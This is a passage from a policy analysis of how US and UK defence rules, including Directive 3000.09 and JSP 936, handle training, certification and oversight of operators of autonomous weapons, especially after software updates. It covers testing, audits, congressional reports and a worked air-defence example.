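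Testing the machine is much cheaper than testing people, because a computer can run thousands of simulated attacks overnight. Testers can therefore detect small changes that a 20-run exam would miss. The July 2025 memo also tells commands to prefer drones with realistic training simulations. Such simulations would make short refreshers cheaper, provided that the manufacturer updates them along with the drone. Otherwise crews will practise on the drone's old behaviour.

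With this option, testers may not look for the right things. An update can make the battery more accurate overall but worse at recognising one type of friendly aircraft, and a test that checks only critical safety features and average accuracy could miss this. Operators and instructors therefore need to tell the testers which behaviours the crew relies on, including unwritten rules such as "it ignores slow drones".

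#### Limiting updates

A service can also issue fewer updates. If it combined them into two releases a year and recertified its crews at each release, their certificates would always match the software. Operators would have time to learn how the weapon behaves, and course writers would know their deadlines in advance.

But the enemy can change its drones within those six months. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quoted Hegseth as saying the lesson from Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". A battery that can't recognise a new type of drone until the spring release may endanger the base more than one whose crew's training is slightly out of date. Any limit would need an exception for urgent changes, and in wartime most changes might qualify.

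For most weapons, retraining crews when the weapon's behaviour changes is probably the best of these rules, because it focuses their time on the changes that create risk. It would work better if each certificate recorded the software version used in the test. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its operators' training, which is hard if the record doesn't show which version that training covered.

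### Training under the Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who trains and certifies drone operators. For now, the services are responsible for both, and most announcements since September suggest they will at least keep control of operators' careers.

When Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, he said the department was introducing new frameworks for job specialties "within each military department". The services had already started. The Navy created a robotics warfare rating (an enlisted job specialty) in February 2024 (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). The Army's robotics technicians graduated two days after Hegseth's speech.

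Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also create a component command, which would normally supply its forces to the new headquarters. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that a memo of 1 October directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

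In a memo of 30 November, the command's planners set themselves a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on robotics careers. A news search on 6 December found no report that they had met it. The direction might establish common job titles and let each service write its own tests, or it might set the kind of shared standard that the July 2025 memo removed for small drones.

The memo's next deadlines matter more for certification. Vincent reported that the planners are to discuss the command's proposed acquisition and "service-like" authorities with Congress by 31 December, and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate whatever authorities are available if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The command's approved mission is to work with industry and the services to build and sustain unmanned capabilities, with no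 mention of training or certifying operators.

Special Operations Command is one possible model. Federal law makes its commander responsible for training assigned forces and running specialist courses, while the services keep control of promotions and assignments. If the new command followed this model, a drone operator might have a career in the Army but hold a certificate from the joint command.

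Responsibility for software has begun to move away from the services. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo dated 29 June, gave a single manager authority over small and medium-sized drones, counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarms, except in existing major acquisition programmes. The manager oversees operational testing and the development of tactics, sets safety certification standards and can stop a system from being fielded. The memo has no clause on certifying operators.

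According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, Hegseth appointed Owen West and Max Strasiser to run the portfolio manager's office, which is also leading the work to set up the new command. The people planning the command therefore also oversee the testing that could reveal when an update has changed a drone's behaviour. They are well placed to require developers to tell the services' schools about such changes before an update goes out. The June memo doesn't require this notice, but it does require the Pentagon's policy office to coordinate with the portfolio manager on any revision of autonomy policy. That would include the overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09, which could add a clause on retraining after software changes.

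## How compliance is checked in the United States

The armed services train their own operators, certify them and keep the records. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 assigns no outside body to check those certificates, although several bodies see part of the evidence.

| Check | Who does it | What it covers | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The service that supplies the operators | Whether each operator completed the training | Some course rules |
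| Operational testing | Service test agencies and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | How trial crews perform with the weapon | Unclassified summaries, mainly for larger programmes |
| Senior review | Three senior officials, with support from a working group | Evidence about the training, for weapons that are not exempt | Normally nothing |
| Inspection | The department's inspector general and the services' own inspectors | Whatever the inspectors choose to examine | Many unclassified reports |
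| Outside audit | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Mostly what Congress asks about | Most unclassified reports |
| Congressional oversight | The defence committees | Notices of policy changes, waivers and deployments | Laws, hearings and some letters |

### The service's own check

Certification is the only check that should cover every operator, including the crews of weapons that are exempt from senior review. The people who certify operators also have the most direct evidence of how they perform. An instructor on the airbase battery's course has watched each operator deal with a false track, while an auditor in Washington will probably never see this.

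A military service has reasons to certify operators who haven't finished their training. If a unit needs a crew abroad soon and two operators haven't completed their simulator runs, the officer who signs their certificates may also have to fill the posts. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require someone independent to sign the certificates, and it doesn't require the services to send certificates or pass rates to the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who oversees training policy.

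The public can see the training rules but mostly not the records of who has met them. For example, a public Marine Corps message requires attack drone operators to take a 120-hour course, but the Corps uses its training database to record which operators in a squad have taken it.

### What operational testing can reveal

Operational testing is the closest thing to an independent examination of training, although it assesses the weapon and its users together. Federal law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A service test agency gives the weapon to a unit that has taken the planned training course, then watches the unit use it on mock missions. For larger programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan and reports separately to the Secretary and Congress.

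Suppose four crews test the airbase battery, and in two of them an operator orders it to hold fire after an interceptor has launched. In interviews afterwards, both operators say they thought the order would bring the missile down. The same wrong belief in two crews suggests a fault in the course rather than one person's lapse.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the trial crew was not typical of the crews who will operate the weapon. The trial crew may have spent weeks with the manufacturer's engineers, while the crews who take over a year later get a shorter course from a service school. An assessor should compare the training of both groups before relying on the test.

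The test office has publicly criticised operator training before. About ten years after the Patriot shoot-downs in Iraq, it judged in its annual reporting that Patriot training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements. It added that many experienced operators had moved to another missile-defence system before the test. But the office can't order the Army to lengthen a course, and Hawley was still complaining about the length of Patriot courses in 2017.

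In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that does this work to be cut from 94 staff to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The effect on training is hard to measure, because there is no record of what an unwritten assessment would have found. A smaller staff can still read a service's test report, but it can probably send fewer people to watch and interview the crews. A problem like the hold-fire misunderstanding is easy to miss in a report, where it may appear only as two late orders.

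GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, has also found gaps in testing policy. It made 13 recommendations in a December 2025 report, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

Another problem is that since June 2026 the portfolio manager for unmanned systems has been responsible both for acquiring most small and medium-sized drones and for overseeing their operational tests. That official can act quickly on a bad result, but is also under pressure to deliver drones on time.

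### The record of senior review

The three senior reviewers depend heavily on evidence from the service that wants the weapon. The directive doesn't require them to question a crew or check a sample of its certificates, and their working group doesn't have to include a training specialist, so a weak course with good paperwork could pass review.

The public record of these reviews consists of a few remarks. According to the 2019 statement, no weapon had yet needed a review, and in 2022 an official said that no part of the department had triggered the process. No later statement on the number is known, so outsiders can't tell how many reviews, if any, had taken place by December 2026.

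A total of zero in 2022 could reflect the fact that most weapons with some autonomy are semi-autonomous or defensive, and therefore exempt. It could also mean that the services were interpreting the exemptions too broadly, or designing weapons to qualify for them by including a step for operator approval that was only nominal.

The 2023 text requires written records of exemptions. These records would help show which explanation is right, but the department does not have to publish them.

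### Inspectors general

The department's inspector general can start an audit without a request and has a legal right to the department's records. Inspectors could take a battery's duty roster, ask for each operator's certificate and interview the operators about the last software update. That would test certification more directly than operational testing or senior review. The Secretary can block an audit that needs certain sensitive information, such as operational plans, but the law then requires notice to Congress.

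The services have their own inspectors and auditors, who are more likely to visit a particular unit. They are less independent, though, because they answer to the leaders who must provide the certificates.

Inspectors also influence what outside auditors can find. In August 2025 the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* recommended that DoD officials agree procedures with GAO for handling requests for highly sensitive information. Evidence on operator training could easily be that sensitive, since a good exam for the airbase crew is in effect a list of things that fool the battery.

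### GAO's audit of responsible AI

On 14 October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), a report on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO did not audit operator certification, so its findings can't show whether any crew had a valid certificate. Several news outlets nevertheless treated the report as a verdict on the Pentagon's AI weapons.

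The audit is still relevant to the directive because paragraph 1.2.f applies the department's AI ethical principles to weapons that use AI, and the Responsible AI programme is meant to put those principles into practice. The department's 2022 plan for the programme had 64 lines of effort, or separate pieces of work. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of them (45%) were incomplete in April 2026.

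The office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials, who were building their own governance system, had trouble finding out about other organisations' practices while the council was not meeting.

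#### The survey of ten projects

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including all its military services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. One official from each answered questions about a single AI project. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

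| Subject | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the Responsible AI tenets | Four said the project's requirements were not aligned |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said it would happen and three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some and four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

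The ten projects included automatic target recognition, but not all of them were weapons. GAO warned against generalising from the sample, so the four answers out of ten do not show that 40% of Pentagon AI projects ignore the tenets. The department had counted 378 projects by February 2026, a figure that officials thought was too low. The answers also predate the January 2026 AI strategy by several months. GAO ran the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, when the coordinating council was inactive or had only just restarted.

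Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring. She also noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. A project can therefore depart from them without breaking a binding rule. Projects for weapons that use AI have less freedom to do this, because the directive itself imposes the ethical principles behind the tenets.

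The answers on monitoring are the most worrying for operators. A rule that requires crews to be retrained when a weapon's behaviour changes depends on somebody noticing the change. If nobody monitors a target-recognition model after deployment, the crew may discover a problem during an attack, before the testers do.

The four officials who had identified no operational risks may also deserve more attention than the six who had, because a risk must be identified before people can be taught about it. The four may have very safe projects, or they may not have looked hard enough.

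#### What GAO found on training

The GAO report contains little about training. It lists training among the services that the department's Chief Digital and AI Office provides to help others develop and deploy AI. Officials told GAO that more access to experts on the department's guidelines would help them use AI responsibly. The office helps provide education on the guidelines, but it is understaffed.

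Two comments from the services matter more to course writers. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps response said Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. An Air Force response said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Paragraph 2.9.b.(8) requires operators to understand a system's limitations, but an instructor can't explain limitations the manufacturer hasn't disclosed. The service would have to find them by testing or require their disclosure in the contract.

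An earlier audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that need AI skills. That workforce is a different group from weapon operators, but the department would have a similar problem if it couldn't list the "relevant personnel" who, under its ethical principles, are supposed to have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

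GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. In August 2025 the department moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has run the Barrier Removal Board since January 2026. That official therefore oversees both the programme for responsible use and a board that can waive some of the rules.

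GAO could also audit operator certification, and Congress could ask it to. Its Responsible AI audit started with a provision in a Senate committee report and ran from September 2024 to October 2026. In that time, a battery with a software update every eight weeks would have gone through about 13 versions. With an audit that slow, GAO can judge whether a service has a sound certification system, but not whether its current crews are ready.

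The department can add to the delay by responding late to GAO. Between mid-May and mid-November 2023, it missed the deadline for 55% of its comments on GAO reports and almost 70% of its reviews for sensitive information. GAO warned that such delays can harm its ability to publish reports that inform Congress.

### Reports to Congress

Congress receives 30-day notices of policy changes and waivers. The 2025 defence act also requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees should therefore learn of the overdue revision of the directive even if the department issues it without publishing it.

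The committees could learn from these reports how many weapons have passed senior review, which the public doesn't know. None of the three duties is specifically about operators, so a committee that learns of a deployment would still have to ask who trained the crews, how long the course lasted and who signed the certificates. It can ask in a hearing or a letter, but as Gallego found in June, a letter from one senator doesn't guarantee a prompt reply.

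#### The 2027 defence bill

A draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, largely following a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would:

- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the existing review process a legal duty
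- require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- give the test office the job of ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The repository would probably improve training the most. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut Patriot training despite anecdotes about the system's near misses with friendly aircraft. A written record would have made that decision harder to defend and given instructors real cases to teach. The targeting records would also help, because an instructor could compare what the machine did with what the crew thought it was doing.

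The draft would add work for the test office while the department is trying to cut its budget. Congress decides the budget and could fund the staff needed, but a legal duty alone would not provide them.

Observers disagree about how much the draft clarifies the phrase "human judgment." NOTUS reported that it doesn't explain what such judgment would look like. The Arms Control Association treats the requirements on supervision, intervention and records as an attempt to elaborate on the phrase. Those requirements elaborate on what a weapon must allow people to do, but the services would still decide what those people must know.

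Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, warned that any policy on this technology may be outdated six months later. That is a good reason to keep technical details, such as the number of simulator runs, out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to require each service to set and revise such a number.

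The committee's provisions were still not law on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version in mid-July because of the war in Iran. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voting law (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

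An assessor working in December 2026 should check whether Congress has since passed the bill and which sections remained after the negotiations. Unless the provisions on autonomy have become law, the department can still rewrite the equivalent parts of the directive on its own authority.

### Secrecy and internal accountability

The department justifies checking its own compliance by pointing to the chain of command. It told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On this view, a commander who uses a weapon with untrained operators has broken an order and can be disciplined without an outside auditor.

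The department also has good reasons for secrecy. If it published what the airbase battery's crew learn about decoys, an enemy would know which decoys to build. Even a pass rate could help an enemy if it revealed that crews usually fail against one type of drone.

Hegseth also argued for speed in a January speech that NPR quotes, describing military AI as a race and calling "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. By that reasoning, more reviewers would delay getting a useful weapon to the people who need it.

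Critics reply that responsibility after the event is a poor substitute for checks beforehand. Commanders can be held responsible only for duties clearly assigned to them. Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would implement policy without thinking through the consequences. GAO's findings partly support that concern, because an internal system with seven of ten posts empty and a council that stopped meeting can't check much. Human Rights Watch's complaint about who decides on exemptions has the same basis.

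The critics have the better argument on disclosing basic facts, such as how many weapons have passed senior review, how often each service reviews its courses and whether commanders need certificates. These facts seem unlikely to help an enemy defeat a particular weapon. The public learned that training was inadequate from the test office's criticism of Patriot training and the British summary of the Tornado inquiry, neither of which explained how to defeat the system. The department has a much stronger case for withholding exam questions, detailed test results and the names of operators.

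### The evidence file

Someone with access to the department's records could judge the operator training for a weapon from the following file. The last column shows what an outsider can expect to find.

| Item | What to look for | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and any exemption | Modes and targets that match what the course teaches | No |
| Doctrine and TTPs | Current versions, with dates | Some doctrine, but rarely TTPs |
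| Task analysis and training objectives | Mental tasks, false alarms and enemy interference | Rarely |
| Syllabus and periodic reviews | A set interval, a named reviewer and the changes made | Partly, as with the Marine drone courses |
| Operators' certificates | The weapon, mode, software version, date and signature | No |
| Commanders' training records | Training for whoever sets the area and time limits | No |
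| Exam results | Separate scores for real and false targets, including resits | No |
| Operational test report | How the trial crew trained and which mistakes it made | Sometimes, in summary |
| Software change log | A decision after each update on whether to retrain | No |
| Senior approval or waiver | Any conditions that affect the operators | No, though Congress receives notice of waivers |
| Accident and near-miss reports | Changes to the course afterwards | Sometimes, after a serious accident |

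The directive doesn't require a service to keep every item in this form. For example, it doesn't require records of exam scores or software versions, so lacking them is not automatically a breach. But a service without them would struggle to show that its operators understand the current version of the weapon.

An assessor should start with the duty roster and check that each person on it has a certificate, because a list of certificates would not show anyone who operated the weapon without one. The roster should include the staff officers who choose targets and the commanders who switch on automatic mode, even if the service doesn't call them operators.

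Checking every record may take too long, and a small sample can miss a serious problem. If *N* people operate the weapon, *d* of them lack a valid certificate and the assessor checks *n* at random, the chance of finding none of the *d* is:

C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. Suppose a service has 200 operators and the assessor checks 20. If 20 of the 200 lack certificates, the assessor has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only four lack certificates, the chance falls to 35%, and the assessor would have to check 87 records to raise it to 90%. With a database, checking all 200 would be easier, and the assessor could use the time saved for interviews.

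In the interviews, the assessor can ask each operator what the last software update changed and what the crew now does differently. If the change log shows that the battery began treating slow drones as targets in October, and three operators with valid certificates still say it ignores them, the service has met the literal wording of paragraph 2.9.b.(7) but failed paragraph 2.9.b.(8).

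## The United Kingdom's rules under JSP 936

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, requires people who work with AI to be competent in their roles, but it does not require anyone to certify individual operators. A British assessor therefore could not start by checking a duty roster against operators' certificates.

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook for the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence's civilian staff. The ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament because it is not a statute. Some JSPs are not public, according to *Joint Service Publication (JSP)*, the ministry's list of the published ones.

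Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, dates from November 2024. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. Its cover note says that in many ways the document describes an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Organisations that can't yet comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, with the first due by November 2026, so readers should check for a newer version before relying on the paragraph numbers below.

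### Wider than weapons, but vaguer about them

JSP 936 covers almost all AI in British defence, including target recognition, logistics planning and language models for human resources work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. Paragraph 11 specifically includes decision-support software, so JSP 936 covers the target-recommendation tool that probably falls outside Directive 3000.09. The staff officer who uses the tool counts as an "end user".

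The policy is less specific about weapons. It doesn't sort them into autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised types, and it has no list of exemptions. A House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems, but the government declined in the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). That response came nine months before JSP 936, so it can't show how well the ministry has followed the policy.

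The British test is "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", whereas the American test is "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the cover note, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry therefore has no list of acceptable weapons.

The policy may not cover some older automatic weapons. Paragraph 32 distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which only perform pre-programmed actions. The policy's idea of AI includes expert systems, which follow rules written by people, so an old air-defence computer might count as AI, but paragraph 12 leaves such cases to judgment. Even if it does count, paragraph 13 says only that AI already in service "should" be brought into line with the policy as far as possible. The British policy might therefore not cover the automation involved in the 2003 Tornado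 loss, while the American directive would cover it because of what the weapon does.

### The duties on training and competence

The table lists the provisions on training, competence and understanding. "P" marks the preface, which has its own numbering. A "major organisation" is one of the ministry's largest divisions, such as the Army. The policy calls these Top Level Budget organisations, and each has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO).

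| Paragraph | Force | Who has the duty | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | "Is responsible for" | Defence AI Centre | Coordinate training requirements for AI-specific roles |
| P7 | "Is responsible for" | A person nominated by each major organisation | Ensure that all staff working with AI are suitably qualified and experienced |
| P7 | Must | The same person | Work with the RAISO so that training meets the organisation's needs |
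| P8 | Should | Nobody named | Combine basic AI training with training for the role |
| 20 | Must | Heads of major organisations and chief executives | Ensure that commanding officers and managers given authority are competent |
| 49.c | Must | Nobody named | Ensure that relevant people understand the system and its outputs |
| 61 | Must | Nobody named | Identify who interacts with the AI and how much they need to understand |
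| 62–63 | Should | Nobody named | Give each group suitable explanations |
| 75 | Must | Nobody named | Define the operating conditions and tell operators what they are |
| 87 | Must | Senior leaders | Review ethical risks with advice from qualified and experienced people |
| 103 | Must | RAISO | Set up roles with defined responsibilities and competencies |
| 122 | Must | Nobody named | Involve users in development and testing, including after updates |
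| 128 | Should | Nobody named | Plan for changes in the skills that staff need |
| 129 | Neither word | Nobody named | Train users, and those who decide when to use the system, to understand its limits |
| 130 | Should | Nobody named | Cover those needs in the training needs analysis |
| 131 | Should | Nobody named | Consider training people and AI together |
| 131 | Must | Nobody named | Provide assurance for each human-AI team that trains in this way |
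| 183 | "Responsibility of" | Leaders at all levels | Ensure that staff stay competent |
| 184 | Should | Nobody named | Analyse the competencies each AI role requires |
| 185 | Must | Nobody named | Train and supervise staff until they are competent |
| 186 | Must | Nobody named | Bring in outside support where the ministry lacks competence |

Paragraph 129 covers operators in the most detail. It calls for training on how the system behaves, how well it performs and how far to trust it in different conditions. The scenarios must include edge cases (unusual situations near the limits of what the system can handle) and cases that force the crew to fall back on other ways of working. For the airbase battery, these might include a friendly drone that looks like a rocket, and a failure that leaves the crew to identify targets by hand.

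But paragraph 129 calls all this "critical" and "essential" without using "must" or "should", the only two words whose force the policy defines. An organisation that taught its operators nothing about edge cases would ignore the plain intention of the text, but it could still argue that it had broken no compulsory rule if its operators were competent under paragraph 185.

The paragraph in JSP 936 covers commanders, because the users who need training include people "responsible for making decisions regarding the employment" of AI systems. The officer who turns on automatic mode in the airbase example is clearly one of these users. The American certification clause, by contrast, mentions only operators.

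Paragraph 56 also states that an AI system's behaviour is not solely the operator's responsibility, and that the people overseeing AI must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the quality of the training data. This spreads responsibility more widely than the Pentagon official did in telling NOTUS that it lies with the operator and the chain of command.

### SQEP in practice

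Britain judges competence by whether staff are "suitably qualified and experienced personnel" (SQEP). The preface to JSP 936 requires them to be SQEP both for their role and for "the nature of the AI" they work with, so an operator who is competent on one weapon does not automatically count as competent on another. In this respect the test is more demanding than the Marine Corps' drone certificates, which don't record the model of drone.

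The policy doesn't define the standard any further. Paragraph 182 states that the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles when it published the policy. The ministry expects people in existing roles to do most of the work, and the requirements for those roles may need reassessing. The RAF would probably start with its existing standard for air-defence operators and decide what to add for the learned software.

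Paragraph 185 of JSP 936 requires supervision until staff are competent, which partly solves the problem that nobody has experience on a new weapon. For example, a new operator might work 20 shifts beside someone who can take over the console. The first crew would have nobody to supervise them in this way, so paragraph 186 would probably lead the RAF to bring in the manufacturer's staff.

A service can still issue certificates under its own rules, which would make compliance much easier to prove. Without a certificate or an equivalent, an assessor would have to judge an operator's competence from course records, supervisors' notes and interviews.

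### One weapon through the procedure

Suppose the RAF buys a battery like the one in the airbase example, with a learned model that distinguishes rockets from aircraft. JSP 936 suggests a fairly clear order for the development steps through its requirements, though it doesn't prescribe a single process.

#### Ethical risk assessment

The programme team must assess ethical risks at the outset and again after material changes. It has to identify everyone the battery could affect, including its crew, civilians and the targets of military action, and it must assess each mode separately. The team then combines the likelihood of each risk with its impact to give the battery an overall rating, which determines who approves it:

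| Rating | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | Oversight at the level of the whole ministry, such as its committees for requirements and investment |
| Moderate or minor | The major organisation, which can delegate approval further down |

If a programme uses AI for "kinetic effects", which in practice means weapons, and its rating is high enough to require top-level ownership, it must go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team. Unlike the US rules, which might exempt the battery because it is defensive, JSP 936 gives it no automatic exemption. But a low rating could keep the decision inside the RAF.

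Paragraph 88 bases approval on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Training is often one of those safeguards. If a model mistakes one in every 1,000 passing friendly aircraft for a rocket, and trained operators stop nine out of ten of the resulting attacks, the residual risk is one attack in every 10,000 passes. If the training course doesn't exist yet, that figure is a forecast, and an optimistic one could mean that a more junior official makes the decision. Approving officials should also ask what the risk would be if operators stopped none of the attacks.

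#### Operating conditions

The team next defines the battery's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to work. This might cover rockets and small drones within 15 kilometres, in rain but not in dust storms. Paragraph 75 also requires measures to keep the system's behaviour within limits, which can concern place, time or function. One limit might be a ban on firing across the runway approach.

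Operators have to know these conditions because they may be the first to notice that a dust storm is coming. Paragraph 171 separately requires developers to demonstrate safe behaviour when the model receives inputs outside its domain.

#### Training need

The team must then analyse which functions the battery performs and which people perform in every mode. The analysis must show that humans remain accountable for the battery's effects and in control of them. It also provides evidence for the legal weapon review and the safety case.

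An impossible task should come to light at this stage. If users in a mock-up can't recognise a friendly aircraft in the time the display gives them, the team can change the display before anyone builds it. Paragraph 122 requires users to take part in development as well as testing, which makes such trials compulsory. The American checklist for formal development doesn't mention training.

The training needs analysis covers the remaining human tasks and identifies who has to learn what. JSP 912, the ministry's rules on human factors, governs much of the design work but, according to a footnote, does not specifically address AI.

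#### Safety case and approval

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Paragraph 191 requires the team to include any risks unique to AI. If the case relies on operators stopping nine out of ten mistaken attacks, it needs evidence that they can, such as simulator results.

The approving official then sees the risk rating and the evidence for it. Unlike paragraph 4.1.d of the American directive, JSP 936 doesn't list training among the items the official must check. Training comes up only if the team has presented it as a safeguard or the official asks about it.

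If the battery came from abroad, the RAF's RAISO, or someone acting for that officer, would also have to be satisfied that its AI met British policy. In an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed that AI the ministry buys has to meet the same standard as its own. This is difficult to check if the manufacturer keeps its model secret. When full visibility isn't possible, paragraph 64 recommends "alternative strategies", such as extra testing, but doesn't require them.

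### When the model or the surroundings change

JSP 936 covers changes to a system in more detail than the American directive. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Users must also take part in testing after developers retrain a model, so the crew of an air-defence battery might notice, for example, that it no longer ignores slow drones.

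If the RAF moves the battery to a base beside a busy civilian airport, it must re-examine how people control the battery. While the battery is in use, the RAF must monitor the surroundings and the model's performance, and must withdraw the battery for review if its behaviour goes outside acceptable limits.

None of these paragraphs orders the RAF to retrain the crew. That duty has to be inferred from the preface, which ties competence to the nature of the AI, and from paragraphs 183 and 185, which require leaders to keep staff competent and staff to be trained until they are. If an update means that operators no longer understand the battery, they are arguably no longer SQEP and must have more training. This reading is reasonable but not official, and retraining would still depend on somebody noticing that the operators' understanding is out of date.

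Suppose an update to the model in the earlier example doubles its mistakes to two in every 1,000 passes. The new mistakes look unfamiliar, so operators stop only six out of ten. The battery would then attack a friendly aircraft eight times in every 10,000 passes, compared with one before (0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008). Tests of the model alone would show only that its mistakes had doubled, so the eightfold increase in attacks on friendly aircraft could go unnoticed.

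CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the requirements for monitoring and for continued assurance after changes do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. The RAF could close part of this gap by requiring the battery's manufacturer to supply a plain list of changes in behaviour and a matching simulator update with every release. Paragraph 203 recommends that contracts consider through-life support and the need for people to understand the AI, but it mentions neither the list nor the simulator update.

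### What JSP 822 adds

JSP 936 refers to a training needs analysis but does not explain how to carry one out. A course writer needs JSP 822, the Ministry of Defence's general rulebook on training, for those instructions. The ministry's *Defence direction and guidance for training and education (JSP 822)* calls the rulebook the authoritative policy on training. JSP 822 has ten volumes, and the ministry last updated its page for them in November 2025.

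The most important volumes for the battery are the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Individual Training*, *Collective Training* and *Assurance of Training in Defence* (all 2024). The table shows where these three and the volume on simulated training cover matters that JSP 936 leaves open.

| What JSP 936 leaves open | Where JSP 822 covers it |
|---|---|
| How to prepare, schedule and resource a course | Volume 2, on individual training |
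| What to do about trainees who fall behind | Volume 2, in its section on remedial training |
| What happens if a service can't deliver the training | Volume 2, in its section on training deficiency |
| Whether the course works | Volume 2, in its section on evaluation |
| How to train a whole crew or unit | Volume 3 |
| How to check the training organisation | Volume 5 |
| Simulators | Volume 6 |

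The section on training deficiency could be especially useful after a software update. If the simulator still runs the old version, the school can't teach the new one. JSP 822 treats an inability to train as something to be managed, so the gap should be recorded without waiting for the simulator to be updated.

British course designers use the Defence Systems Approach to Training (DSAT), which starts from job analysis and objectives, much as American courses do. They evaluate a course by testing trainees and by checking afterwards whether they can do the job. The later check matters a great deal for a battery that rarely makes mistakes, because a supervisor may notice that new operators never question the display, which their exam scores might not show.

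The ministry checks training at several levels, called lines of defence. The Defence Academy's *Training Assurance (formerly Training Audit)* describes a three-day course for the people who carry out these checks. First-line checks compare a training organisation with its own management system, and second-line checks compare it with the DSAT quality standard. DSAT gives assessors a common standard for judging a school, which the American directive does not.

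But an assessor who is an expert on training may know little about machine learning. The battery's course could have clear objectives, good instructors and careful records, yet never show trainees a false track. JSP 936 lists what users need to understand, which would help such an assessor notice the omission. However, its published version does not link that list to JSP 822, which is missing from the 16 related JSPs it names. The ministry removed some references to internal policy before publication, so the internal version may include the link.

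### Part 2 and the practitioner's handbook

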